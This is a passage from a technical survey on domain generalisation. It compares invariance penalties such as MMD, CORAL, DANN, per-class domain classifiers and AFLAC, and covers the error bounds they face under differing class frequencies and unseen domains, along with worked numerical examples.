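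For MMD with a fixed bandwidth, the reduction depends on how the domains differ. If $k$ is the order of the lowest moment that differs and $s$ is the scale of the features, the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel is roughly proportional to $s^{2k}$ when the features are small. Dividing the features by 10 then reduces the penalty 100-fold if the means differ, and 10,000-fold if the means agree but the variances differ. In the example of the normal distribution and the values $\pm1$, the lowest moment that differs is the fourth, and the same division reduces the squared MMD from 0.044 to about $7\times10^{-9}$, a factor of more than six million. A characteristic kernel detects differences in every moment, but when the features shrink, differences in the higher moments add almost nothing to the penalty.

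*Orthogonal Representation Learning for Estimating Causal Quantities* (2025) argues that multiplying features by a factor below 1 lowers the MMD because it brings all points closer together. This doesn't always hold for a Gaussian kernel. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 10 and means 10 apart, a kernel with bandwidth 1 is close to zero for most pairs of points, even within a domain, and the squared MMD is 0.031. Dividing the features by 10 raises it to 0.177. Shrinking the features reliably lowers the MMD only once they are small relative to the bandwidth.

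One remedy is to normalise the features before computing the penalty. *Closed-form Expressions for Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Applications to Wasserstein Auto-Encoders* recommends this for autoencoders, partly because one bandwidth then works throughout. In domain generalisation, the normalisation has to use statistics pooled over all domains, because normalising each domain separately would make the means and variances equal by construction and leave little for the penalty to measure.

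### Domain classifiers with limited weights

In practice, a domain classifier's weights can't grow without limit, because training takes a finite number of steps and often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If the feature is 0 at one hospital and 0.01 at the other, a logistic domain classifier needs a weight of about 919 to assign the correct hospital a probability of 99%. With a weight of 10, it still picks the correct hospital every time, but with a probability of only 51%. Its loss is 0.668, barely below the 0.693 it would get by assigning each hospital a probability of 50%.

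Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, derive a formula that shows the effect of weight decay. They consider a linear domain classifier trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy. Suppose there are two equally common hospitals, coded as $+1$ and $-1$, and one feature $wx$, where $w$ sets its scale. If $c$ is half the difference between the hospitals' means of $x$, $q$ is the average of $x^2$ and $\mu_B$ is the strength of weight decay, the best classifier lowers the domain loss by

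$$\frac12\cdot\frac{c^2w^2}{q\,w^2+\mu_B}.$$

When $w$ is large, $\mu_B$ hardly matters and the expression is close to $c^2/2q$, whatever the scale. When $w$ is small, it is close to $c^2w^2/2\mu_B$, a multiple of the squared difference in means. A single domain classifier can therefore behave like an ideal adversary for large features and like an alignment penalty for small ones. For $q=1$ and $\mu_B=0.001$, the penalties shrink as follows, each relative to its own value at scale 1 or, for the classifier with weight decay, to the ceiling $c^2/2q$:

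| Scale $w$ | Squared difference in means | Covariance loss | Ideal domain classifier | Linear classifier with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | $10^{-8}$ | 1 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1 | 0.001 |

The domain classifier's architecture also limits which differences between domains it can detect. Liu, Bousquet and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Approximation and Convergence Properties of Generative Adversarial Learning*, studied adversaries that compare real with generated data. They prove that if the adversary is linear in a fixed set of features, its penalty reaches its minimum exactly when the means of those features are the same in both datasets, whichever divergence the method is meant to minimise. A DANN with a linear domain classifier therefore has the same optimum as a penalty on the difference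 in feature means between domains.

The hidden layers of a deeper domain classifier compute additional functions of $z$, and the means of those functions must also agree across domains. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) proves that if the divergence under a neural-network adversary is zero, the features entering the adversary's last linear layer have equal means under both distributions. DANN therefore also matches averages, but of functions that the domain classifier learns.

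### When a penalty eliminates a feature

These comparisons cover only the penalties. Wang, He and Cui also include the label loss and ask which features a network keeps as $\lambda$ grows. They use Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a magnet loses its magnetisation at a critical temperature. In their simplest model, the network turns an input $x$ into the feature $wx$ and predicts $\theta wx$. The product $\beta=w\theta$ measures how much the prediction relies on $x$. If $x$ is a shortcut, meaning its link with the label fails in new domains, training should bring $\beta$ to zero.

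In this model, the penalty on means is proportional to $w^2$ and the penalty on covariances to $w^4$, which is why the reductions above are 100-fold and 10,000-fold. The powers also determine whether a penalty can remove a shortcut completely. When $w$ is near zero, a useful feature lowers the label loss by an amount that grows like $w^2$, once $\theta$ has adjusted to $w$. The penalty on means grows at the same rate and can outweigh this benefit, but the penalty on covariances is negligible by comparison for small enough $w$, so it can't remove the shortcut completely.

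For squared loss, Wang, He and Cui give the exact value that training settles on:

$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ measures how well $x$ predicts the label in training, $m$ is the curvature of the label loss, $\gamma$ measures how strongly $x$ varies between domains and $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ belong to a quadratic penalty on $w$ and a quartic penalty on $w\theta$. With the values from one of their tests, $a=0.5$, $m=2.25$, $\gamma=1$ and $\mu=0.2$, the reliance on the shortcut is:

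| Penalty weight | Quadratic penalty only | Quartic penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.109 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0.091 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.003 |

The quadratic penalty eliminates the shortcut at $\lambda_2=(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma=1.05$. This threshold depends heavily on the weight decay $\mu$. It rises to about 12.5 with $\mu=0.02$ and to 125 with $\mu=0.002$, because the network can then shrink the feature and enlarge the final weight with little increase in the weight-decay term. Without weight decay, no finite penalty on the means would eliminate the shortcut in this model.

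In this analysis, CORAL belongs with linear-kernel MMD only if it includes the means, as the implementations in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) do. Both penalties then have the same leading term, in $w^2$. The original covariance loss has a leading term in $w^4$, so it weakens a shortcut only gradually. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD has a leading term in $w^2$ if the means differ and in a higher power if they agree. DANN with weight decay also has a leading term in $w^2$, though its penalty later levels off. So for nearly eliminated features, the penalties differ mainly in whether they respond to differences in means, and DANN with weight decay behaves like the ones that do.

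Wang, He and Cui found the same pattern in small neural networks. In synthetic data with one stable feature and one shortcut, matching the means removed the shortcut at a finite penalty weight, whether or not the covariances were matched too. Matching the covariances alone reduced it slowly. DANN's results varied widely with the random seed, so its local formula predicts the outcome of full training poorly.

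They also trained networks on the digit task from Colored MNIST, noisy labels included, but replaced colour with a bright mark in the corner. The mark predicted the label well in four training domains, and its link with the label was reversed in the test domains. They report AUC, the probability that the network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. A network that used only the digit could reach about 0.75 on the noisy test labels. At $\lambda=10^6$, the results were:

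| Method | Effect of the mark on the output, relative to plain training | AUC for digits with true labels | AUC in the test domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Matching means | 0.010 | 0.981 | 0.734 |
| Matching means and covariances | 0.010 | 0.980 | 0.731 |

Both penalties removed the mark almost entirely and kept the digits, but the experiment suited them. The mark appeared in 43% to 57% of images, depending on the training domain, so its average differed between domains. In Colored MNIST, half the images are red in every domain, so a penalty on means has no such difference to act on. The training domains in this experiment also contained identical digit images. When Wang, He and Cui gave each domain different but carefully matched images, both methods' results varied much more between runs, and some networks lost much of their ability to recognise digits.

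Sampling noise probably contributed to that loss. In the synthetic data, the stable feature had the same true mean in every domain, but its sample means differed. With 256 examples per domain and $\lambda=100$, these differences made the penalty on the stable feature about 14 times as strong as weight decay. With 8,192 examples, the penalty was about a quarter as strong as weight decay, and the networks kept the stable feature up to higher values of $\lambda$.

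## Differing class frequencies and matching within classes

Tumours are more common at some hospitals than at others. A penalty that makes the distribution of features, pooled across classes, the same at every hospital also removes this difference from the features, so a classifier that relies on them must make mistakes.

Suppose 50% of patches at one hospital and 90% at another show tumour, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both (marginal invariance). Any classifier that sees only the features then labels the same share $r$ of patches as tumour at both hospitals. If it labels 70% as tumour at the first hospital, where only 50% are, at least 20% of its answers there are wrong. In general, a hospital's error rate is at least the difference between $r$ and the true share, so

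$$e_1+e_2 \;\ge\; |r-0.5|+|0.9-r| \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

The average error is at least 20%, even if a pathologist could recognise every tumour in the original patches. Changing the classifier's threshold only moves errors from one hospital to the other. To avoid any errors at the first hospital, for example, the feature extractor has to give the features of normal tissue to 40 tumour patches out of every 100 patches at the second.

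The bound is weaker when the feature distributions match only approximately. Let $t$ be the total variation between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The shares that a classifier labels as tumour at the two hospitals can then differ by up to $t$, so its error rates must sum to at least $0.4-t$. For the classifier to be nearly perfect at both hospitals, $t$ must be at least about 0.4. A domain classifier can then identify the hospital about 70% of the time, for example by guessing the second hospital whenever the features indicate a tumour.

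### The Jensen–Shannon bound

Zhao and colleagues proved a bound in terms of the divergence that DANN minimises. If $J_Y$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two domains' class frequencies and $J_Z$ the divergence between their features, then whenever $J_Y\ge J_Z$,

$$e_1+e_2 \;\ge\; \tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{J_Y}-\sqrt{J_Z}\Big)^2.$$

The proof uses the square root of the divergence as a distance. Applying a classifier can't increase this distance, so the two domains' predictions are at least as close together as their features. Within each domain, the distance between true and predicted class frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate. By the triangle inequality, the distance between the two domains' true class frequencies is therefore at most the distance between their features plus the square roots of their error rates.

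Zhao and colleagues use a divergence with a maximum of 1, so their logarithms have base 2. For frequencies of 50% and 90%, $J_Y$ is 0.147 bits, and the bound under perfect invariance is 0.073. (With the natural logarithms of the earlier sections, the bound would be 0.051.) The bound of 0.073 is less than a fifth of the elementary bound of 0.4, and the ratio shrinks as the frequencies get closer. At 50% and 60%, the elementary bound is 0.1 and the divergence bound is only 0.004.

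*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends the bound to any number of classes and shows that it also covers an adaptation method whose domain classifier receives the features multiplied by the network's class predictions. Conditioning on predicted labels therefore doesn't avoid the problem. Domain generalisation has an advantage here because the true labels are available in every training domain.

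To see whether such damage occurs in practice, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN to adapt between three collections of digits: MNIST, USPS and SVHN. In four tasks, accuracy on the test domain rose for fewer than ten iterations and then slowly declined, while training accuracy kept improving. The decline became steeper when they made the class frequencies more unequal. In one experiment they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, and in another they kept only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros. If all digits had been equally common beforehand, either change would force the error rates on the two domains to sum to at least 27 percentage points under perfect invariance.

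The results fit the theory, but they don't isolate the effect of differing class frequencies, because the collections also differ in appearance and Zhao and colleagues report no run with equalised frequencies. Marginal matching can fail even when class frequencies are equal, as their counterexample in the section on theory shows.

### One domain classifier per class

Class-conditional invariance avoids the conflict because it compares hospitals only within each class, so tumours can be more common at one than at the other. A perfect classifier's output is invariant in this sense whatever the class frequencies are. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if the invariance holds exactly, the error rates in the two domains sum to at most twice the highest error rate for any class in the first domain, so a classifier that performs well on every class in the first domain also performs well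 in the second.

Li and colleagues introduced a method for this purpose in the 2018 paper cited earlier for its derivation of DANN's divergence. The method replaces DANN's single domain classifier with one per class. The tumour domain classifier is trained to identify the hospital from tumour patches alone, and the normal one does the same with normal patches. Because the hospitals' tumour rates don't help either classifier, the reversed gradient doesn't train the feature extractor to hide them.

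Splitting the data leaves each domain classifier with fewer examples, and Li and colleagues warn that it may overfit when a class is small. They therefore add another domain classifier that sees all classes, but with weights that make the classes equally frequent in every domain. If domain $m$ has $N_m$ examples, of which $N_{m,k}$ belong to class $k$, and there are $K$ classes, an example of class $k$ gets the weight

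$$\beta_m(k) = \frac{N_m}{K\,N_{m,k}}.$$

At a hospital with 900 tumour and 100 normal patches, each tumour patch gets a weight of 0.56 and each normal patch a weight of 5, so each class has a total weight of 500. The feature extractor minimises the label loss while raising the losses of all $K+1$ domain classifiers, with a single penalty weight $\lambda$ shared across them.

The weights remove the frequency difference that caused the 0.4 bound, but they don't guarantee class-conditional invariance. If the features of tumour and normal patches were swapped at one hospital, the balanced mixture would be unchanged. Only the per-class domain classifiers and the label loss penalise such a swap.

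Small classes also cause problems for the weighting. In a domain with ten classes and 1,000 examples, the only example of a class gets a weight of 100. If a class is missing from a domain, the formula divides by zero. Office-Home has 65 classes and four domains, with about 60 images per class in each domain. A batch with 32 images from each domain contains, on average, about half an image per class from each domain.

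Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on rotated digits, VLCS and PACS. For the digits, they drew between 80 and 160 training images per class and domain at random, so that class frequencies varied. Averaged over the four unseen domains in each dataset, the accuracies were:

| Method | Rotated digits | VLCS | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 85.7% | 67.3% | 65.3% |
| One domain classifier, all classes pooled | 87.4% | 68.2% | 67.6% |
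| One domain classifier per class | 86.7% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Reweighted domain classifier only | 88.1% | 68.7% | 66.4% |
| Full method | 88.2% | 69.6% | 68.9% |

Ordinary marginal matching beat plain training on all three datasets, so the class frequencies did not differ enough to make it harmful on average. The full method added 0.9 to 1.4 points over marginal matching. On the digits, which had the fewest images per class, the per-class domain classifiers alone did worse than the pooled one, as expected if they overfit.

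PACS is harder to explain. There the per-class part alone beat the full method, and reweighting alone did worse than unweighted matching, although Li and colleagues say that class frequencies vary more in PACS. They attribute the result to per-class domain classifiers learning poorly from the images of a single class, but this would predict the opposite ranking. They also give no error bars, so the smaller differences may be chance. (Later benchmarks with standardised tuning appear in the section on controlled comparisons.)

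### Class frequencies in the unseen domain

Even with perfect class-conditional invariance, the joint distribution of features and labels differs between the training data and an unseen domain with different class frequencies. Li and colleagues balance the classes in the merged training data, so their method matches the joint distribution only if the unseen domain is balanced too. They expect reliable results on unbalanced domains if the features almost completely determine the label.

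Suppose a feature vector implies a 60% probability of tumour when the classes are balanced. By Bayes' rule, the same vector implies only 14% at a new hospital where 10% of patches show tumour, so the most likely label changes from tumour to normal. A vector that implies 99.9% under balanced classes still implies 99.1% at the new hospital, so class frequency matters mainly for uncertain patches.

The overall error rate can change as well. If a classifier misses 20% of tumours and wrongly flags 5% of normal patches at every hospital, its error rate is 12.5% where half the patches are tumour and 18.5% where 90% are. An adaptation method can estimate the new frequencies from unlabelled test-domain data. Tachet des Combes and colleagues do this by comparing the classifier's predictions on that data with its known pattern of errors. A domain generalisation method cannot do this during training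 because it has no data from the test domain.

### Only as much invariance as accuracy permits

In *Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization*, Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2019) ask how much domain information a network can remove without losing accuracy. Their answer uses entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, and mutual information $I$, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

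If the label reveals something about the domain, features that determine the label must reveal at least as much. Akuzawa and colleagues prove that perfect invariance and optimal prediction are incompatible whenever

$$I(D;Y) > H(Y\mid X),$$

where the right-hand side is the uncertainty about the label that remains when the whole input is known. For two equally common hospitals with tumour rates of 50% and 90%, $I(D;Y)$ is the 0.147 bits computed above. Random errors in about 2% of the labels would already raise the right-hand side to this level. The theorem is then silent, but the conflict remains. With 5% label noise, knowing the true class would give error rates that sum to 0.1, whereas marginal invariance still requires at least 0.4.

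When the input determines the label exactly, features that allow perfect accuracy can leave at most $H(D\mid Y)$ of uncertainty about the domain. At this maximum, they reveal exactly as much about the domain as the label does. In the hospital example, the maximum is 0.853 bits, compared with 1 bit under marginal invariance.

Their method, adversarial feature learning with accuracy constraint (AFLAC), trains an ordinary domain classifier $h$. The feature extractor doesn't try to make it fail. Instead, it minimises

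$$L_y + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(D\mid Y=y)\,\|\,h(z)\big),$$

which pulls the domain classifier's output towards the domain frequencies among examples with the same label. For a tumour patch, the target is 36% for the first hospital and 64% for the second. For a normal patch, it is 83% and 17%. If the features determine the label and the domain classifier is ideal, reaching these targets everywhere amounts to class-conditional invariance, and the method needs only one domain classifier however many classes there are.

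To isolate the effect of the targets, Akuzawa and colleagues also trained a version for marginal invariance, using the overall domain frequencies $P(D)$ as the target. Their datasets included rotated digits, in which the digits 0 to 4 become rarer from one angle to the next, and WISDM, which contains movement data from people wearing a sensor. Class and domain are linked in WISDM partly because some unathletic participants avoided jogging and stairs. IEMOCAP contains emotional speech by ten actors, each of whom is a domain.

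| Dataset | Plain training | DANN | AFLAC with $P(D)$ | AFLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased rotated digits | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 94.2% |
| PACS | 67.4% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 68.0% |
| WISDM | 84.0% | 83.8% | 83.7% | 84.4% |
| IEMOCAP | 62.4% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 64.0% |

The clearest evidence comes from the digits. With 0° as the unseen angle, the class-dependent targets improved the F1 score by 3.6% for the digits whose frequency varied and by 1.9% for the others. In a milder version of the dataset, the improvements were 1.2% and 1.6% respectively, so the digits whose frequency varied no longer benefited more.

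The results on real datasets are less convincing. AFLAC's lead over the marginal version on IEMOCAP comes entirely from one actor, for whom AFLAC scored 74.3% and the marginal version 64.7%. Across the other nine actors, the marginal version did slightly better. On WISDM, the method of Li and colleagues, which uses a separate domain classifier for each class, also reached 84.4%.

AFLAC may be more useful because it is less sensitive to $\lambda$. DANN and the marginal version sometimes beat it when $\lambda$ was well chosen, but their accuracy dropped sharply at other values. Validation on the training domains didn't reliably find the good values.

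### Whether inputs cause labels

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) argue in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* that whether to match within classes also depends on how the data arose. They want predictions that would stay the same if some irrelevant attribute $A$ of the input had been different, a property they call counterfactual invariance. Ordinary data never contain both versions of an input, so the paper derives statistical patterns that a counterfactually invariant predictor must show.

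Suppose the inputs are film reviews, the label is the star rating and $A$ is the genre. The writer's opinion causes the text, so the label causes the input. If fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror, words of praise will be more common in reviews of romantic comedies. A model that responds only to praise will then predict high ratings more often for that genre, and a marginal penalty would penalise this difference even though it is correct. Among reviews with the same rating, the model's predictions don't depend on genre, so the correct pattern is class-conditional independence.

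The causal direction reverses when the label is whether readers found a product review helpful, because the text causes their votes. Let $A$ be the review's sentiment, and suppose that books get more positive reviews and that book buyers also vote "helpful" more readily. A model that judges only the quality of the writing should give similar predictions for positive and negative reviews overall. But among reviews that readers marked as helpful, the weaker ones come disproportionately from books, and so tend to be positive. Matching within classes would therefore penalise the model for recognising quality, so the predictions should be matched marginally, across all reviews.

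This second result assumes that a common cause, here the type of product, links the attribute and the label. If data selection creates the link instead, the class-conditional pattern applies even when inputs cause labels, provided the link is purely spurious.

Veitch and colleagues tested the marginal and class-conditional penalties by applying MMD to the predictions of BERT, a language model. The label was the score of an Amazon review, which causes the review's text. They altered the words "the" and "a" in the reviews to carry an irrelevant signal. Switching that signal changed the predicted label in 1.4% of cases with the class-conditional penalty and in 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced ordinary accuracy.

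One experiment used real sentiment as the attribute and swapped positive and negative adjectives to measure how much the predictions changed. The penalty that fitted the causal direction made models less sensitive to the swap and more accurate when the link between sentiment and label changed. When labels caused the text, marginal matching was the wrong penalty and made the model more sensitive to the swap.

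In tumour detection, disease causes the appearance of tissue, which favours matching within classes. Li and colleagues make the same argument for object recognition. The causal direction is less obvious if the label is a pathologist's reading of the slide, since the image then causes the label.

The theory is also hard to apply to domains because the attribute $A$ isn't a domain label. All its values occur in every domain. When Veitch and colleagues add a separate domain variable to one of their label-causes-input models, they again arrive at class-conditional matching, but call the agreement "essentially a coincidence". In their example, $A$ is the review score and the domain is the website, and we would expect moving a review to another site to affect its quality.

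Satisfying the statistical pattern also doesn't ensure counterfactual invariance. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) goes further, showing that conditional independence implies nothing about how close a predictor is to being counterfactually invariant, or how likely it is to be so. The experiments suggest that the penalties may still help, but a low penalty doesn't guarantee that the model ignores the attribute.

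### When class frequency depends on the data source

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measure what happens when the relationship between source and label changes, which they call provenance shift. For example, a clinic might first contribute notes that researchers selected because they mention drug abuse, and later send its ordinary notes, in which such mentions are rarer. A model that has learned to recognise the clinic's style will then predict drug abuse too often.

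The sources are the same in training and testing, so this isn't domain generalisation in the strict sense. It does test directly whether a penalty stops the model from using the source as a shortcut. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on six text datasets, keeping both sources and both classes equally common overall. In training, the positive class was about four times as common in one source as in the other, roughly 80% against 20%. In the test, they reversed the two rates. The table gives the accuracy for whichever source the model handled worse:

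| Task and source | Plain training | DANN | Conditional DANN | CORAL | MMD | Downsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse, institution | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Mortality, admission route | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech, dataset | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Mortality, patient's sex | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
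| Entailment, fiction or not | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Toxic comments, race mentioned | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

Downsampling discards training examples until the classes are equally frequent in both sources, and then trains normally. It matched or beat every penalty on all six datasets, often by a wide margin. Repeating examples from the smaller groups also helped, though usually less. Results with the penalties were mostly within a few points of plain training, and the standard deviations over five runs were as high as 0.09.

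Conditional DANN's results are surprising because Tan and colleagues derive class-conditional independence as the right goal for this setting. Their version uses one domain classifier that also receives the label, so it doesn't test Li and colleagues' separate domain classifiers. The way they selected $\lambda$ may also explain the results. Their validation data had the same link between source and label as the training data, so a model that relies on the source would still do well on it. They did not test this explanation.

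The bound from the start of this section shows that DANN was far from marginal invariance on the drug-abuse notes. With positive rates of 20% and 80%, perfect invariance would force the error rates to sum to at least 0.6, but DANN's summed to at most about 0.3. The total variation between its feature distributions at the institutions must therefore have been at least about 0.3.

Downsampling succeeds by changing the label loss. Once the training data are balanced, the source no longer helps to predict the label, so the model is much less likely to rely on it. Li and colleagues' weights $\beta$ would balance these datasets in the same way, at 0.625 for the common class in each source and 2.5 for the rare one, but they apply the weights only to the domain loss. The label classifier still trains on data in which the source predicts the label 80% of the time.

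With class rates of 20% and 80%, balancing by downsampling keeps only 40% of the examples. Tan and colleagues point out that balancing becomes much harder with many rare categories, because the rarest one limits how much data remains. Downsampling also can't balance a class that is missing from one of the sources.

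## What theory guarantees for an unseen domain

Balancing class frequencies removes one cause of failure, but it does not guarantee anything about how the model will perform on an unseen domain. Any guarantee needs an assumption about that domain, because for any fixed classifier one can construct a domain where it is almost always wrong. The best-known result concerns the easier problem of domain adaptation, and most later results build on it.

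### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider yes-or-no labels, a training domain $S$ and a test domain $T$. Let $e_S(f)$ and $e_T(f)$ be the error rates of a classifier $f$ in the two domains. For every $f$ in a chosen class $\mathcal F$,

$$e_T(f)\;\le\; e_S(f)+\Delta(S,T)+e^*.$$

The first term is the error in the training domain. The second is a divergence between the domains, based on how often two classifiers disagree:

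$$\Delta(S,T)=\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal F}\big|\Pr\nolimits_S(f\neq f')-\Pr\nolimits_T(f\neq f')\big|.$$

The third is the best joint error, $e^*=\min_{f'\in\mathcal F}\,[e_S(f')+e_T(f')]$, which is the sum of the two error rates of the single classifier that does best on both domains together. (Ben-David and colleagues call it $\lambda$, but it has nothing to do with the penalty weight.)

The proof compares $f$ with that best joint classifier, $f^*$. When $f$ is wrong on a test input, either $f^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so $e_T(f)$ is at most $e_T(f^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement in $T$. That rate is at most $\Delta$ higher than their rate of disagreement in $S$. When they disagree on a training input, at least one is wrong, so that rate in $S$ is at most $e_S(f)+e_S(f^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

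The divergence $\Delta$ depends on how well a classifier can tell the two domains apart. The classifier guesses the domain from whether two functions $f$ and $f'$ in $\mathcal F$ disagree on an input. If the domains are equally common and the best such classifier is right with probability $a$, then $\Delta=2a-1$. At 60% accuracy, $\Delta$ is 0.2, so with a training error of 5% and a best joint error of 4%, the test error is at most 29%. At 75% accuracy, $\Delta$ alone is 0.5, so the bound is no better than guessing.

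This is the argument behind DANN. Labelled training data make it possible to lower the first term. Features that a domain classifier can't separate lower the second, and this requires only unlabelled data from the test domain. The third term is usually assumed to be small. In domain generalisation, much less of the argument remains:

| Term | Domain adaptation | Domain generalisation |
|---|---|---|
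| Training error | Measurable | Measurable |
| Divergence from the test domain | Measurable with unlabelled test data | Not measurable |
| Best joint error | Requires test labels | Requires test labels |

DANN can then reduce only the divergences between training domains, which, as Sicilia and colleagues point out, don't appear in the bound at all.

With finite samples, the bound has a fourth term, which grows with the flexibility of the classifier. For a linear classifier on 512 features, with 100,000 unlabelled images per domain and 95% confidence, this term is about 1.4. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here, and the term is larger still for a deep network, which is far more flexible. Researchers therefore use the bound mainly as a guide to what training should minimise, and its main weakness for that purpose is the unmeasured third term.

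### Perfect alignment with every label reversed

Zhao and colleagues show how an increase in the third term can offset reductions in the other two. In their example, training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2. Test inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that assigns label 1 to everything between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes in either domain.

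Now suppose the feature extractor folds the two domains together:

$$g(x)=\begin{cases}x+1 & \text{if } x\le 0\\ x-1 & \text{if } x>0.\end{cases}$$

Both sets of features are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can beat chance, and CORAL and MMD are both zero. But features above 1/2 have label 1 in training and label 0 in the test, and features below 1/2 have the reverse. Any prediction from a given feature value is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. A classifier's two error rates always sum to 1, so one that is perfect in training is wrong on every test input.

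The bound still holds. For classifiers that assign label 1 to an interval, $e^*$ is 0 before folding and $\Delta$ is 1, because an interval can cover one domain and miss the other entirely. After folding, $e^*$ is 1 and $\Delta$ is 0. Folding has moved the whole amount from $\Delta$, which can be estimated from unlabelled data, to $e^*$, which can't.

Plain training would have done better, because any interval that fits the training labels starts at −1/2 and ends at 0 or beyond, so its test error is at most 50%. The label-shift bound doesn't predict the failure either, since both classes are equally common in both domains.

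If both domains were training domains, the label loss would prevent the fold, because the labels would contradict each other at every feature value. This is an advantage of domain generalisation over adaptation, but it protects only the training domains. An unseen hospital could still end up folded onto them.

### Two equally invariant features

The fold is contrived, but *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* produces the same failure just by dropping a variable. Inputs have two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between −1 and 1. In both domains, the label is 1 when $x_2$ is positive. Training inputs evenly fill the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, so their coordinates always have opposite signs. Test inputs fill the other two quarters, where the signs agree.

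Suppose the feature extractor keeps only one coordinate:

| Feature | Rule that fits the training data | Same distribution in both domains? | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Label 1 if $x_1<0$ | Yes | 0% | 100% |
| $x_2$ | Label 1 if $x_2>0$ | Yes | 0% | 0% |

(The printed example has the wrong sign in the first rule and the wrong index for the feature that fails.) Both features minimise the label loss and the domain penalty, so the training objective doesn't favour the right one. Unlabelled test data don't help, even though there is a feature that is invariant and predicts the label perfectly in both domains. Labelled examples from the upper-right quarter would help, because they contradict the rule based on $x_1$. Additional training domains can therefore rule out a misleading correlation only if it fails in at least one of them.

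The general problem is that features can discard information. A classifier with the full input can do anything that a classifier with only the features can, so restricting the model to features can never lower the best joint error and may raise it. The restriction can lower the divergence but not raise it. In this example, keeping only $x_1$ raises $e^*$ from 0 to 1.

Discarding information can also change the relationship between features and labels. When $x_1=-0.5$, every training input has a positive $x_2$ and label 1, while every test input has a negative $x_2$ and label 0. Each complete input has the same label in both domains, but if $x_2$ is discarded, the label for $x_1=-0.5$ differs between them. An invertible feature extractor avoids this problem because it never merges different inputs, but it also can't make separate domains overlap, which is the purpose of matching. The paper's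 own bound only requires the training features to cover the test features, not to have the same distribution, but it still includes an unobservable term for lost information unless the features are invertible.

The paper used DANN to adapt from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to versions with some of the digits removed. Test accuracy fell steadily as more digits were removed, although the training data covered every remaining digit. A new classifier, trained on DANN's features with test labels, did almost as well as a network trained entirely on the test domain, so the features still contained enough information about the labels. This doesn't show that the best joint error, $e^*$, was small, because a new classifier trained on test labels would also be perfect in the folding example. Estimating $e^*$ requires training one classifier on labels from both domains. A practitioner could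 do this for a training hospital held out as a mock test domain, but not for the real test domain.

### Unseen domains near a mixture

Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching*, prove a bound designed for domain generalisation. They assume that the unseen domain $U$ is close to a mixture of the training domains. To draw an example from a mixture, one picks training domain $i$ with probability $\pi_i$ and then takes an example from it. With $\pi_i$ belonging to the mixture nearest to $U$, the bound is

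$$e_U(f)\;\le\;\sum_i\pi_i\,e_i(f)+\gamma+\varepsilon+\ell.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the divergence between the unseen domain and that mixture, $\varepsilon$ is the largest divergence between any two training domains, and $\ell$ is the average difference between the labelling rules of the mixture and the unseen domain. If the unseen domain is exactly a mixture and the labelling rule is the same everywhere, $\gamma$ and $\ell$ are zero, and the error is at most the weighted training error plus $\varepsilon$.

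Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that training should reduce $\varepsilon$ by making the domains hard to tell apart. Their method trains one classifier per training domain to separate that domain from the others, so the number of classifiers grows with the number of domains rather than the number of pairs.

This supports matching less than it appears to. When the unseen domain is exactly a mixture of the training domains and the labelling rule is shared, the error is the weighted average of the training errors, so $\varepsilon$ is unnecessary. Suppose a model has error rates of 4% and 10% at two hospitals, and a new hospital's patches come from the first hospital's distribution three quarters of the time and from the second's otherwise. The error there is $0.75\times4\%+0.25\times10\%=5.5\%$, however different the two hospitals are. Whatever the weights, it can't exceed 10%. Labelled training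 data are enough to measure this limit, without a domain classifier.

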